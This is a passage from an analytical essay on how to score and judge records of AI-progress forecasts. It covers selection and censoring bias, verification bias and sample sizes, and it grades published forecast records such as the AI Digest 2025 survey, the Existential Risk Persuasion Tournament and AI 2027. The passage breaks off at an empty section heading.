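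Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names and measures this problem. He simulated 100,000 events, each with its own bell curve for when it would happen and a random deadline. The forecaster in the simulation knew every curve exactly, so her forecasts were perfect. But when Lehmann checked her calibration at ten evenly spaced times, her forecasts looked too low at every check except the last, when all the deadlines had passed.

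He then collected 435,259 forecasts on the 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of these questions had been scheduled for a later date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did five years before the deadline. For forecasts of the same probability, events happened 1.47 percentage points more often when those 35 questions were included than when they were left out.

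The direction of that shift was certain in advance because all 35 events had happened. If every question counted equally, 35 extra Yeses among 2,018 questions could raise the overall frequency of Yes by at most 1.7 points, so the shift was close to the largest that so few questions could cause. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record, but researchers who download the raw data have to correct for it themselves.

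The bias is probably worse in AI records, because many AI questions have deadlines years away. Charles Dillon encountered it in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. He looked at 41 questions about when something would happen in AI, and only seven had resolved. Six of those seven events had happened earlier than predicted, five of them before the date by which forecasters had given them a 25% chance of happening. Those seven questions alone would suggest that forecasters had badly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

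Dillon suspected that this was a selection effect, so he went back to all 41 questions and checked how likely forecasters had thought each event was to happen by then.

| Forecast chance of having happened by the check | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

These forecasts imply between about 6 and 16 events in total, and 7 happened. So the full set gives no reason to think forecasters expected too little progress. Dillon concluded that, if anything, they expected slightly too much, but he put little weight on this because the sample was small. Commenters on one question in the bottom row said it perhaps should have resolved Yes, which would make that row three out of five.

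Paleka and colleagues found the same selection in datasets that researchers use to test AI forecasters on past events. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had resolved early. The first dataset included only resolved questions, such as whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A model can get a very good score on that question without forecasting, by inferring from the test's date in the 2020s that the question could not have resolved No yet.

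### Waiting for the scheduled date

Lehmann proposes keeping a question only if its scheduled date had passed by the time of data collection, whatever the answer. Paleka and colleagues recommend a similar rule, keeping a question only if the evaluator could by now have verified every possible answer. In the example, this leaves the 100 one-year questions after two years, and the observed frequency is the correct 40%.

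The rule discards the 20 milestones that models have already reached, along with the 80 open questions. Organisers can still publish the scores for the 20, because they are final, but shouldn't include them in an average until the other 80 are due. The rule also leaves only short-range forecasts, and someone who forecasts well one year ahead may do badly four years ahead. In the worst case, it leaves no forecasts to judge. In 2008, the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, so under this rule nobody can judge the calibration of those forecasts before 2038.

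A milestone question with a confirmation window is ready to be counted only when the window ends. The exam question from earlier has a deadline of 31 December 2027 and accepts evidence until 31 March 2028. In January 2028, examiners can confirm a claim and the question resolves Yes, but the lack of a confirmed result doesn't yet mean No. Anyone who counts only resolved questions in February will therefore again find too high a share of Yeses.

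The rule also works only if someone resolves questions on time. The person who wrote many of the AI questions in Dillon's study told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he still hadn't. An evaluator should grade such questions herself or treat them as open, because leaving them out could bring back the bias if successes attract more attention than failures.

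For people who can't wait, Lehmann suggests assuming that the risk is the same every year. A 40% chance over four years then becomes about 12% a year (1 − 0.6^(1/4)), or 22.5% over the first two years, which is close to the 20 successes out of 100 in the example. But this assumption would be unfair to a forecaster who expected most of the successes in the last year, which is a reasonable view if AI progress is accelerating. The result would depend as much on the evaluator's assumption as on the forecast.

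### Scoring a distribution over dates

It is better to ask forecasters when they expect the event, and Lehmann also prefers this. For each milestone, the three forecasters below all give a 40% chance that a model will reach it within four years, but they divide that 40% differently among the years. As before, models reach ten of the 100 milestones each year.

| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total by the end of year 2 | Brier score at that date |
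|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Early | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.170 |
| Late | 2% | 6% | 12% | 20% | 8% | 0.174 |

At the end of year 2, organisers score the probability that each person gave to each event happening by then. All 100 questions have an answer, because 20 of the events have happened and 80 haven't. Organisers don't have to leave out a question or guess how it will end. The scores also separate three people who would have tied on the original four-year question.

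The organisers must set the evaluation date in advance. If they pick a date just after a major launch, they will count an unusual number of successes, which may make forecasters who predicted early dates look best. They must also allow time after the evaluation date for reported results to be confirmed. Scoring at several dates and averaging the results reduces the influence of any one date. The continuous ranked probability score, a common measure for forecasts of dates and amounts, extends this approach by adding up the squared error at every possible date.

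An evaluation after two years doesn't test a forecaster's predictions for years 3 and 4. A forecaster who expected milestones to come later might say that her successes are still ahead, and only the later results can show whether she is right.

### Forecasters who want their points early

Early answers can also change what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who get their score as soon as the event happens and who value points now more than points later. Only a Yes can come early, so these forecasters gain by overstating its chance.

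For the Brier score, the best report for such a forecaster is

(P + E × r) / (1 + E × r)

where P is the probability she believes, E is the part of P that falls in the early period, and r is how much more she values an early score than a late one. Suppose she believes a model has a 40% chance of reaching a milestone within four years, half of it in the first two. If an early score is worth 20% more to her, she does best to report 42.3%. If it is worth 50% more, she should report 45.5%.

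Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behaviour in data from a forecasting tournament. They conclude that existing forecasts of this kind probably overstate the chance that events will happen early. Leaving out questions that aren't yet due doesn't correct this, because the forecasts themselves are too high.

The two biases can offset each other. A record with too many early Yeses makes forecasts look too low, so overstated forecasts can look accurate. In the first example, the rival who said 50% looked perfectly calibrated after two years for this reason, although the true rate was 40%.

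Organisers can remove the incentive by awarding every score on the same day, whatever the outcome. The wait then reduces the value of a good score equally whether the outcome is Yes or No. Waiting four years for any reward might put forecasters off, but those who give a distribution over dates can be scored sooner, on yearly evaluation dates.

### Questions that opened at different times

So far, all the questions have opened on the same day, but in a real record some have been open for years and others for weeks. Suppose 100 questions opened two years ago and another 100 opened one year ago, and models reach ten milestones from each group every year. An evaluator wants to estimate the share of milestones that models reach within two years of the question opening, and the true share is 20%.

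| Questions | Yes in the first year | Yes in the second year | No after two years | Too recent to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened two years ago | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Opened one year ago | 10 | – | – | 90 |

The questions with known answers have 30 Yeses and 80 Noes, a Yes rate of 27%. Censoring weights correct this rate by having each known answer also represent similar answers that can't be observed yet. Each answer's weight is one divided by the chance that a question has been open long enough to produce it. All 200 questions have been open for a year, so a Yes in the first year has a weight of 1. Only half have been open for two years, so a Yes in the second year or a No after two years has a weight of 2. The 20 first-year Yeses therefore count as 20, the 10 second-year Yeses as 20, and the 80 Noes as 160, which gives a corrected Yes rate of 40 out of 200, or 20%.

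The weights treat a question's opening date as random, but organisers usually know it. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, show that this distorts the score if forecasters or their models can also work out the date. Newer questions enter the two-year calculation only if they have resolved Yes. A forecaster who says 20% on the older questions and 100% on the newer ones therefore gets a weighted Brier score of 0.128, which is better than the 0.16 an honest forecaster gets by saying 20% on all of them.

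Calculating the weights from each question's exact opening date doesn't help. The chance of having two years of results is then 100% for an older question and zero for a newer one, instead of 50% for each. Every known answer therefore gets a weight of 1, so the estimate returns to 27%.

A model can learn this trick from the data, even if a human forecaster might never think of it. Kvamme and Borgan tested two neural networks on records from a music-streaming service, predicting when customers would cancel. The records ended on 29 January 2017, so the outcome for many customers was unknown. One network learned only from customers whose outcome was known at each point, so it predicted too many cancellations. With the usual weights, that network still scored better at long horizons than one that handled the missing outcomes correctly.

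Their solution is for the evaluator to judge two-year forecasts using only questions that opened at least two years ago, whether or not the event has happened. In the example, that leaves the older 100 questions, with 20 Yeses and 80 Noes. For one-year forecasts, she can use all 200, with 20 Yeses and 180 Noes. This applies Lehmann's rule separately to each horizon, so the ten early successes among the newer questions still count towards the one-year result. On the streaming data, the two networks ranked in the opposite order under this score.

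Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) found in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the weighted Brier score also favours forecasts that put events too early if some events still haven't happened when observation ends. The problem gets worse at later evaluation dates. AI questions nearly always include such events, since some milestones may take decades or never happen.

### Censoring the forecast as well

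*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, June 2026) offers a more general method. The evaluator first removes from the forecast any detail they can't observe, then scores it. If observation ends after two years, everything later becomes a single outcome, "later or never". The even forecaster's distribution becomes 10% for year 1, 10% for year 2 and 80% for later or never.

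Any proper scoring rule can then be used to score the forecasts. With the logarithmic score, the even forecaster gets −ln(0.1) = 2.303 for an event that happened in either of the first two years and −ln(0.8) = 0.223 for one that hasn't happened. Her mean over the 100 questions is 0.64, compared with 0.68 for the early forecaster and 0.74 for the late one. The method also rewards forecasters for getting the year right, whereas a single Brier score at the end of year 2 doesn't distinguish between events in year 1 and year 2.

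Jonkers and colleagues prove that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs about the period the evaluator can observe. No scoring rule can extend this guarantee to later periods. Two forecasters who agree about the first two years and disagree about the fifth will get the same score until more results come in.

An evaluator who doesn't know every cut-off date can average the score over the possible dates, using weights that must not depend on the forecast. Simulations compared the true distribution with four wrong ones under four patterns of missing data. These scores ranked the true distribution first every time, while a Brier score that recalculated its weights from each forecast ranked it last under one of the patterns.

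Evaluators can easily make a milestone forecaster look better calibrated than they are by filling in open questions with the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose someone gives each of 100 four-year questions a 60% chance of Yes, including 20% for the first two years, but only 40 of the events will happen within four years. After two years, 20 have happened and 80 questions are open. The forecaster's remaining probability for each open question is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50%, so the evaluator adds 40 expected Yeses to the 20 and gets 60 out of 100. The forecaster then seems perfectly calibrated, because the evaluator has assumed that the remaining forecasts are right.

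The proof also requires that observation stop for a reason unrelated to when the event happens. An evaluation date set in advance meets this condition. The condition fails if, for example, METR stops publishing time horizons because models have outgrown its tasks. Reweighting the published results cannot then recover the missing ones.

### Claims that nobody has checked

Answers can also be missing because people choose which claims to check. Suppose developers announce 40 results, and a forecaster gives each one a 60% chance of being true. Outsiders check all 20 of the prominent claims but only five of the 20 obscure ones.

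| Claims | Announced | Checked | Confirmed | Confirmed among checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 20 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Obscure | 20 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| All | 40 | 25 | 17 | 68% |

The forecaster gave each of 40 claims a 60% chance of being true. Of the 25 checked so far, 17 were confirmed, and that 68% rate makes her look too cautious. But the checked claims include only 5 of the 20 obscure ones and all 20 of the others. Counting each checked obscure claim four times to correct for this gives an estimate of 15 + 4 × 2 = 23 true claims out of 40, or 57.5%, which is close to her 60%. A rival who said 70% on every claim would have a better (lower) Brier score on the checked claims, 0.218 to her 0.224, but with the same weighting her score is better, 0.245 to 0.260.

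The method comes from medicine, where doctors often give an expensive follow-up examination only to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that, separately for each test result, they use the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients have it. The example treats prominent and obscure claims separately in the same way.

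The 57.5% is right only if the checked obscure claims resemble the unchecked ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine. Estimates of how often a test result is right are unbiased if that result alone determines who gets the follow-up, but biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient. For AI claims, the other information might be whether the developer cooperates. Suppose developers refused access for the 15 unchecked claims, and only three of those claims are true. The real rate is then 20 out of 40, or 50%. Randomly choosing the five obscure claims to check would prevent this bias.

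Even if the claims to check were chosen at random, a small number of checks would leave the confirmation rate uncertain. If two out of five are confirmed, the rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The problem is even worse for milestones that a model has reached without anyone announcing it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* is a simulation study of the medical version, in which few of the patients who test negative turn out to have the disease. Suppose no success has been announced for 200 milestones, and auditors test ten of them. The corrected estimate is zero missed successes if they find that models have reached none of the ten, 20 if they find one, and 40 if they find two. Organisers who want a missed-report rate for surrogate scoring therefore need to audit far more than ten.

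### Counting every open claim both ways

An evaluator who doubts the assumptions behind the weights can instead count every open claim as Yes, then every open claim as No, and report both results. Of the 40 announcements, 17 are confirmed and 15 are unchecked, so the true rate is between 17/40 (42.5%) and 32/40 (80%). For the 200 one-year and four-year questions after two years, the rate is between 60/200 (30%) and 140/200 (70%).

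The distance between the bounds equals the share of claims that are open. To know the rate to within ten points, an evaluator can have at most 10% of the claims open. The bounds for the 200 questions are too wide to show whether the forecaster who said 40% or the rival who said 50% is better calibrated. But two years before the last deadline, they already show that someone who said 80% on everything is poorly calibrated. This is true even after a margin for chance widens the bounds to about 24% and 76%.

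A weak assumption can narrow the bounds considerably. If the evaluator is confident that no more than half of the 15 unchecked announcements are true, at most seven are, and the upper bound falls from 80% to 24/40, or 60%. The raw rate of 68% is then too high, however many of the 15 are true within that limit. She should publish the assumption with the result so that readers who reject it can use the wider bounds.

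### How many questions it takes to tell 70% from 80%

Even a complete set of answers may be too small to judge calibration. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on 20 questions, and such events happen 70% of the time. There is a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 happen, which would make her look perfectly calibrated or too cautious.

The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of questions. Reliably telling 70% from 80% takes about 137 questions. With that many, if the true rate is 80%, the observed frequency will be within 6.7 points of it 95% of the time, so the evaluator rejects 80% as the true rate if she sees less than 73.3%. If the true rate is 70%, she will see less than 73.3% about 80% of the time and miss the error the other 20%.

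All 137 questions must have forecasts of about 80%. Someone who spreads her forecasts evenly over ten probability groups would need nearly 1,400 questions to test every group this well, though the number needed varies between groups. Comparing two forecasters takes more questions. If one person's events happen 70% of the time and another's 80%, each person needs about 290 questions to show the difference this reliably. For comparing models that predict when events will happen, Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases, but that is a minimum for using the scores at all.

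When Metaculus examined its own record on AI, it found only 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, or about six for each of ten probability groups. The community's mean Brier score was 0.207. Metaculus then simulated outcomes as if every forecast were perfectly calibrated, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record was therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with moderate miscalibration, and Metaculus didn't claim to know which was true.

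With so few questions, testing one broad hypothesis is better than looking at ten separate groups. An evaluator can add up the forecast probabilities and compare the total with the number of events that happened. This uses all the questions at once, but forecasts that are too high in one group can cancel out forecasts that are too low in another.

### Milestones that arrive together

These sample sizes are only right if the questions are independent, and questions about AI milestones often aren't. For example, OpenAI's three benchmark claims for GPT-6 Astra came on the same day. A forecaster who underestimated that model could have been wrong on all three questions, and counting them as three separate mistakes would exaggerate the evidence against her.

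Suppose a set has 140 questions, and each of 14 major releases decides the answers to ten of them. If the answers to any two questions decided by the same release have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be for independent questions. Dividing 140 by this factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Correlation within a group | Equivalent number of independent questions |
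|---|---|
| 0 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 74 |
| 0.3 | 38 |
| 1 | 14 |

If outcomes for questions about the same release have a correlation of 0.3, an evaluator would need about 500 questions from 50 releases to tell a 70% hit rate from an 80% one. Adding more questions about the same 14 releases would barely help.

Dillon looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied about 17.5 successes, and only 11 happened. Whether this shortfall shows overestimation depends on how correlated the questions are. If they were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see 11 or fewer successes just 2.5% of the time, which would suggest the forecasts were too high. Dillon warned that AI progress probably affects many questions together, so the real probability is higher. If every pair of questions had a correlation of only 0.1, it would be roughly 18%, and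 the shortfall could easily be bad luck.

An evaluator can account for correlated outcomes by adapting the bootstrap that METR uses for its time horizons, resampling whole groups of questions instead of families of tasks. Grouping by model release works only for milestones that a model has reached, since the others have no associated release. Grouping all questions by the quarter of their deadline is a reasonable substitute, though a slow year would still affect four groups at once.

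Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, and say the forecasts must also be made on different dates. If someone makes all her forecasts in January 2027, a surprise that spring could affect her results for 2028 and 2029 as well. If she made new forecasts each January, she could take the surprise into account, so one misjudgement about the pace of AI progress wouldn't count against her in every later year.

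## What graded records of AI forecasts show

Several groups have published graded records of AI forecasts. All fall far short of the sample sizes in the previous section, and many of the grades depend on figures from the companies whose results were being forecast.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast eleven results for the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and every question was optional. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part and that the organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, through their mailing list and among their own contacts.

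The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 there would be machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

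| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
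| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk level reaches medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks reaches high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its model autonomy level reaches medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion level reaches high | Medium | 40% chance | Annulled |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
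| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole. The worst was for Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected a high missed-report rate because they thought companies would avoid the scrutiny that high scores on a hacking test would attract, but the companies published anyway. The organisers had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

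The revenue forecast missed by much more. Many respondents seem to have assumed that annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) would double or triple in a year. The starting value was again too low because it used an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

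OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the survey shows how forecasters responded to an unconfirmed claim. Before the announcement, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was below the 24% that o3 was then credited with. The announcement moved forecasts in the right direction, but the new median was around 10% too high.

Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each quantity. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 80% of them would contain the true value. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% did, ranging from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, so one surprise about revenue made dozens of people wrong at once. Only about a third of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval.

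### Whose figures decided the answers

The 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified is from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published scores on the site There's AI For That, marks it as self-reported. The programmer Simon Willison relays a later leaderboard on which the same model came first with 76.8%, using a simple harness that gives it only a command line. Measured against this independent figure, the median forecast of 88% would be 11 points too high instead of 7. The difference between the two scores may come from the harness, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's figure was wrong.

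The RE-Bench question was about a score on "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the outcome of 1.13 is an average over five. The seven-task score would match the forecast of 1.1 if the model averaged 1.03 on the two missing tasks, and would be 0.95 if it scored 0.5 on both. It could also be much higher, since the estimated ceilings for the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53. The 1.13 may come from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), in which case it is also self-reported.

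Cybench has a smaller gap of this kind. The 82% score is Anthropic's own measurement. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she notes that Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and that Opus 4.5 solved 32, which gives the 82%. With the missing task, the score would be 80% or 82.5%, so the forecasters underestimated progress either way.

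OSWorld was the hardest to settle. The corrected outcome of 72.6% is the score the start-up Simular (2025) announced for its own agent on 16 December. The agent described in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) makes several attempts at a task and then selects one. The rules excluded systems that make several attempts and use the test's own grading to pick the best, because the humans in the comparison had only one attempt.

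Traders bet play money on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, which copied its answer from AI Digest. One trader defended a system that used ten runs, arguing that it never sees the test's grading. The trader seems to have read the ban correctly, but the rules also said that the computing for a task must not cost more than paying a person to do it. The median task took a person about two minutes, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Ten runs of up to 100 steps each could easily cost more than that.

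The traders also argued about which version of OSWorld counted. Its developers had released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and scores on the two can't be compared directly. In one comment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is listed at up to 28% on the original and about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%. At one point the plan was to estimate a score on the original version, but a trader later wrote that the revised version counted. The correction from 66.3% to 72.6% decided who won, because it moved the answer from the 60–70% bracket to the 70–80% bracket.

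### Risk levels that OpenAI set itself

The risk questions were about whether a system would "be reported by OpenAI" as having reached a certain level, so an announcement from OpenAI was enough to resolve them. By May 2025, OpenAI had reported medium levels for cybersecurity and for model autonomy, and both questions resolved Yes.

OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, in the middle of the forecasting period. The new version no longer covered persuasion, so the question about persuasion was annulled. It also replaced the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks with a narrower one for biology and chemistry. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous too. It later resolved Yes because, Epoch AI explains, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old description of high risk, which included giving people with basic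 training meaningful help in making a CBRN weapon.

The Yes is defensible if the question was about danger, but as worded, it required a score on a scale that OpenAI had stopped using. Keeping to the plan from May would have been more consistent. The choice greatly affects the group's record because there were so few yes-or-no questions.

| How the weapons question resolves | Brier scores of the median forecasts | Mean |
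|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Annulled | 0.16 and 0.12 | 0.14 |

A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. One decision about one question determines whether the group did slightly worse or much better than that.

### The verdicts under a stricter rule

Suppose AI Digest had accepted only confirmed results.

| Question | Source of the deciding figure | Verdict if confirmation were required |
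|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Possibly Google | No valid score on all seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic | 76.8% instead of 80.9% |
| Cybench | Anthropic | Open |
| OSWorld | Simular | Open |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | Unchanged |
| Three risk levels | OpenAI | Open, or No if the deadline is strict |
| Persuasion | None | Still annulled |
| Revenue | Public reports about private companies | Open |
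| Public concern | Gallup, a polling company | Unchanged |

Only the verdicts on FrontierMath and public concern stay the same. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of its problems, and the polling result on public concern depends on which months one averages. Cotra gives 1% for December 2025, while AI Digest used 0.625%. The median forecast of 2% was too high on either figure.

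If the three risk questions resolved No for lack of confirmation, the median forecasts would have a mean Brier score of 0.29. Judging the respondents by that score would be unfair, because they were asked what OpenAI would report. Requiring confirmation is useful for judging how much we can learn about the models from the record, but it shouldn't replace the rule that people forecast under.

Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, resolved the questions and chose the scoring method, and he had also made forecasts himself. He says in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. There is no sign that he favoured them, and the colleague in 10th place did worst on SWE-bench Verified, where a higher outcome would have improved his score. But an outside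 panel could have resolved the weapons question without raising doubts about favouritism.

A second survey, which asks about the end of 2026, closed on 25 January. Its results have not appeared, but some individual forecasts are public. Cotra's median for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, and in September, Axios cited unnamed people who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Together these figures exceed her median, but neither report included confirmation from the company, and her forecast is for December.

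Cotra also forecast a best 50% time horizon of 24 hours. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure this accurately, so her forecast may turn out to be right without anyone being able to score it.

### What experts expected in 2022

The AI Digest respondents looked only one year ahead. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast risks to humanity over much longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been resolved. It discusses four results about AI, all of which both the experts and the superforecasters had thought unlikely.

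| Result | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions from many school and university subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

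On the olympiad question, the experts' and superforecasters' Brier scores differ only slightly, at 0.84 and 0.95 respectively. Their logarithmic scores differ more clearly, at 2.45 and 3.77. The result is confirmed, but the question could be graded this early only because a model had succeeded, which biases the record against forecasters who doubted that one would.

Part of the experts' advantage on AI may have been general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy, which helped them on AI but hurt them on hydrogen. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts did worse on clean energy, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

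Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it didn't beat the trend formula. Anyone who publishes a graded record of AI forecasts should include such a formula for comparison, because otherwise a score of 0.15 could reflect either insight or easy questions.

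The Forecasting Research Institute has since found a similar error in a newer panel's forecasts. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel's median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute wrote that recent results suggested the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

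The superforecasters may have learned more from their mistakes than the experts did. They were the more sceptical group in 2022, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours is 2028, two years before the experts' date.

The median benchmark forecasts from AI Digest's respondents were much closer to the results than the tournament's, but the respondents may not have been better forecasters. The tournament's forecasts had to cover about three years, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Digest also recruited people who already expected fast progress, which is an advantage in a year of rapid progress. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later, which counts slightly against the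 recruitment explanation.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the next edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The hit rate is 48% if partials get no credit and 57% if they get half credit.

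| Predictions | No credit for partials | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 59 from 2018 to 2024 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| The 10 from 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The State of AI Report's 2025 predictions had two hits, five partials and three misses, so the year's score depends mainly on how partials are counted. The score is 20%, the worst on record, if partials get no credit, and 70%, which is better than average, if they get full credit. The report's website has not always used the same rule for partials. For the 59 earlier predictions, its index of forecasts gives "66% with partial credit", while its page on accuracy gives 59%.

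Half credit causes a further problem if forecasters state probabilities. Suppose a forecaster expects a 40% chance of a hit, a 30% chance of a partial hit and a 30% chance of a miss. If graders record a partial hit as 0.5 and use the Brier score, she does best by reporting her average credit, which is 55% (0.4 plus half of 0.3). Her forecast then no longer shows the 40% chance she gives a hit. It would be better to decide in advance that a partial hit counts as a miss, and to ask separately whether the weaker version of the milestone will happen.

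The report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can judge their calibration. It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because it predicts unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. That is fair, but it means that 48% could be an excellent or a mediocre record, depending on how unlikely the events were.

They do three things well: they never edit a prediction after publication, they give a reason for each verdict, and they keep a miss as a miss even if the predicted event happens later. For example, they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. They graded this as a miss a year later, and it remains one although that spending has since happened. They say most of their misses were about timing, which is a serious fault in a dated forecast.

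*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then improve rapidly to far beyond human ability, all during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, compares the pace of actual events in 2025 with the scenario's, where 100% means on schedule. The overall pace for the measurable predictions was roughly 65%.

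That number depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors first combined predictions on the same subject and then averaged the subjects. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 are about computing power, which they consider less informative than the models' abilities. Their argument is reasonable, and the figure they prefer is less favorable to their own scenario.

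At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid improvement would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic with 84% gives roughly spring 2027 to summer 2028. The choice of averaging method therefore changes the forecast end date by about a year.

On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected rise. Some grades depend on which version of the forecast is used. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was at 66% of the pace in the published graph. The forecasters later found an error in that graph, and progress was at 104% of the pace in the corrected version. The published graph should count in a forecast record, because it was the only one readers had. The corrected version is useful for testing the model behind the forecast.

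The authors also judged that most of their descriptive predictions, which are much harder to check, were on pace. They had written that developers would "frequently" update their models with new training, and they graded this as broadly right. A reader replied that they had never defined "frequently" and that he had imagined daily or weekly updates. They had also predicted that the leading company would have a lead of three to nine months, which they now put at zero to two months. The reader asked how they could grade that without naming the leader.

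The one advantage of self-grading is that forecasters know what they meant, but they may also grade a vague prediction by what they now remember meaning. Neither of these two groups seems to have been especially lenient on the headline figures. Readers can check this only because both groups published the original wording next to the verdicts.

### An outside ledger

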